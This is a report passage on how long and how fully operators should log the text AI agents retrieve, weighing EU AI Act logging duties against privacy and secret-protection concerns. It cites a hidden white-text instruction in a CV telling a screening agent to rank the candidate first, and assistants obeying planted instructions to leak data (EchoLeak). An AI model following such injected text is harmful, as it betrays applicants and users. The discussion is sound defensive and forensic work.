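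Incidents can take much longer than 30 days to surface. Anthropic did not find the fourth Claude break-in, which happened in January 2026, until August. It could investigate because it had kept its own test transcripts. A customer that relied on a 30-day copy would have lost the evidence.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if someone reports a problem. They would also keep logs longer for agents that do riskier things, such as making purchases or giving financial advice, and limit which customers can have zero retention. An operator with zero retention can still keep its own copy, but whether any evidence is preserved is then decided entirely by a party that may later be at fault.

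Users can rarely supply the missing observations themselves. Most products in the 2025 AI Agent Index had no documentation of detailed traces, and even a detailed trace may omit the text the agent read.

### Whether the EU AI Act requires the text

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, including those that employers use to select job applicants. An ordinary email assistant would probably not qualify. The relevant duties are in three articles:

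| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Whoever designs the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider, which puts the system on the market | It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system in its work | It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

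Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* (a law firm's copy of the text) and the European Commission's *Article 26* page both show that other laws, especially data protection law, can override the retention period. The duties in both articles cover only logs that the system generates. If the system never recorded a web page, that page will be missing from the log even if the log is kept for six months.

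None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. For systems already on the market by the relevant date, the duties apply only if the design later changes significantly. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

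It is unclear whether Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logging the text that an agent retrieves. Suppose an agent screening job applications reads a CV with a line in white text telling it to rank the candidate first. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the system must record events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the product after sale and supervising its use. The page doesn't specify whether the log must include the CV's contents or only the fact that the agent opened it at 10:14.

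The best argument that the contents count is the rule's purpose, because a log that shows only that the agent opened the CV won't help anyone identify the planted line as a risk. The Act also defines input data broadly. The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces, covers data that a system acquires directly and uses to produce an output. A page that an agent fetches for itself would fit that definition.

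But Article 12 uses the term "input data" only in its special rules for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Even there, the system has to record the input only when a search finds a match. This explicit requirement for one narrow group suggests that the general rule doesn't always require storing inputs. The more defensible reading is that a provider has to log retrieved text when no lesser record would reveal a foreseeable risk. That would cover the CV, since attacks of this kind are well known, but a court could disagree.

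Technical standards may determine what gets logged in practice. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, went out for consultation in May. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that neither this draft nor its international counterpart was final.

The 2026 amendments also let the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to retain whatever data the office needs to check their compliance. Such an order can stop a company from deleting a log, but it can't recover text that the company's system never stored.

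### The case against keeping everything

The strongest reason not to store this text is that most of it belongs to people who have done nothing wrong. A full log of the contract assistant would contain every email it opened, including messages from people who never agreed to use an AI system and may not know that one read what they wrote. Employees may also reasonably fear that their managers will use an agent's log to watch them. Elastic says leaving out prompts and file contents made its engineers much more willing to accept the system.

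The log would also be worth stealing. Elastic found that its agents constantly opened connection settings files, which often contain passwords. A full record would have collected in one place the contents of those files from more than 1,100 machines. An attacker who broke into it could cause far more damage than most of the incidents it was meant to explain.

Logging can also conflict with protecting trade secrets. An operator may want to keep its system prompt secret after spending months writing it, and the supplier's prices are confidential whether or not the assistant leaked them. Ezell and colleagues write that companies are unsure how the law treats incident data, which discourages them from storing or sharing it.

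These objections are serious, but keeping no record can also harm privacy. After a leak like EchoLeak, a company without logs may not know whose data the assistant revealed, so it can't warn them. Without a log, a worker whose assistant obeyed a planted instruction may be unable to show that they didn't order the leak. A company that loses the log may also face legal penalties.

Several measures can reduce the conflict, though each has a cost:

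- **Mask secrets before storage.** The logging program can replace each password with a code, using the same code every time. An investigator can then see that a password from one file appeared in an outgoing email without learning the password. Masking software will miss some secrets, and it should not remove outside addresses, which may be the main evidence.
- **Require two parties to open the text.** The operator can encrypt the log so that neither it nor an outside auditor can read it alone. This protects employees from casual inspection, but an investigation will take longer to start.
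- **Use a separate encryption key for each user.** Destroying one user's key makes that user's text unreadable. If the hash chain covers the encrypted version, the rest of the log still passes its checks.
- **Show different people different versions.** Ezell and colleagues would put redacted logs in incident reports and give investigators more complete ones on request. An investigator could read the whole system prompt in confidence and publish only the line that mattered.

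If storage is tight, Darinor suggests hashing everything and keeping full copies of whatever would be hardest to reconstruct, especially retrieved documents and memory entries. These priorities also suit inferring intent, because system prompts and tool descriptions are often saved elsewhere, while a web page may change within the hour. They help less with privacy, since the retrieved text is usually the most sensitive.

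An operator may decide that it can't safely keep the text an agent reads, such as a lawyer's correspondence with clients. It can still keep keyed hashes and origin labels, but it should give the agent less freedom. For example, if the operator doesn't log the contents of privileged email, an assistant that reads it should need a person to approve both the file and the recipient before sending an attachment to a new address.
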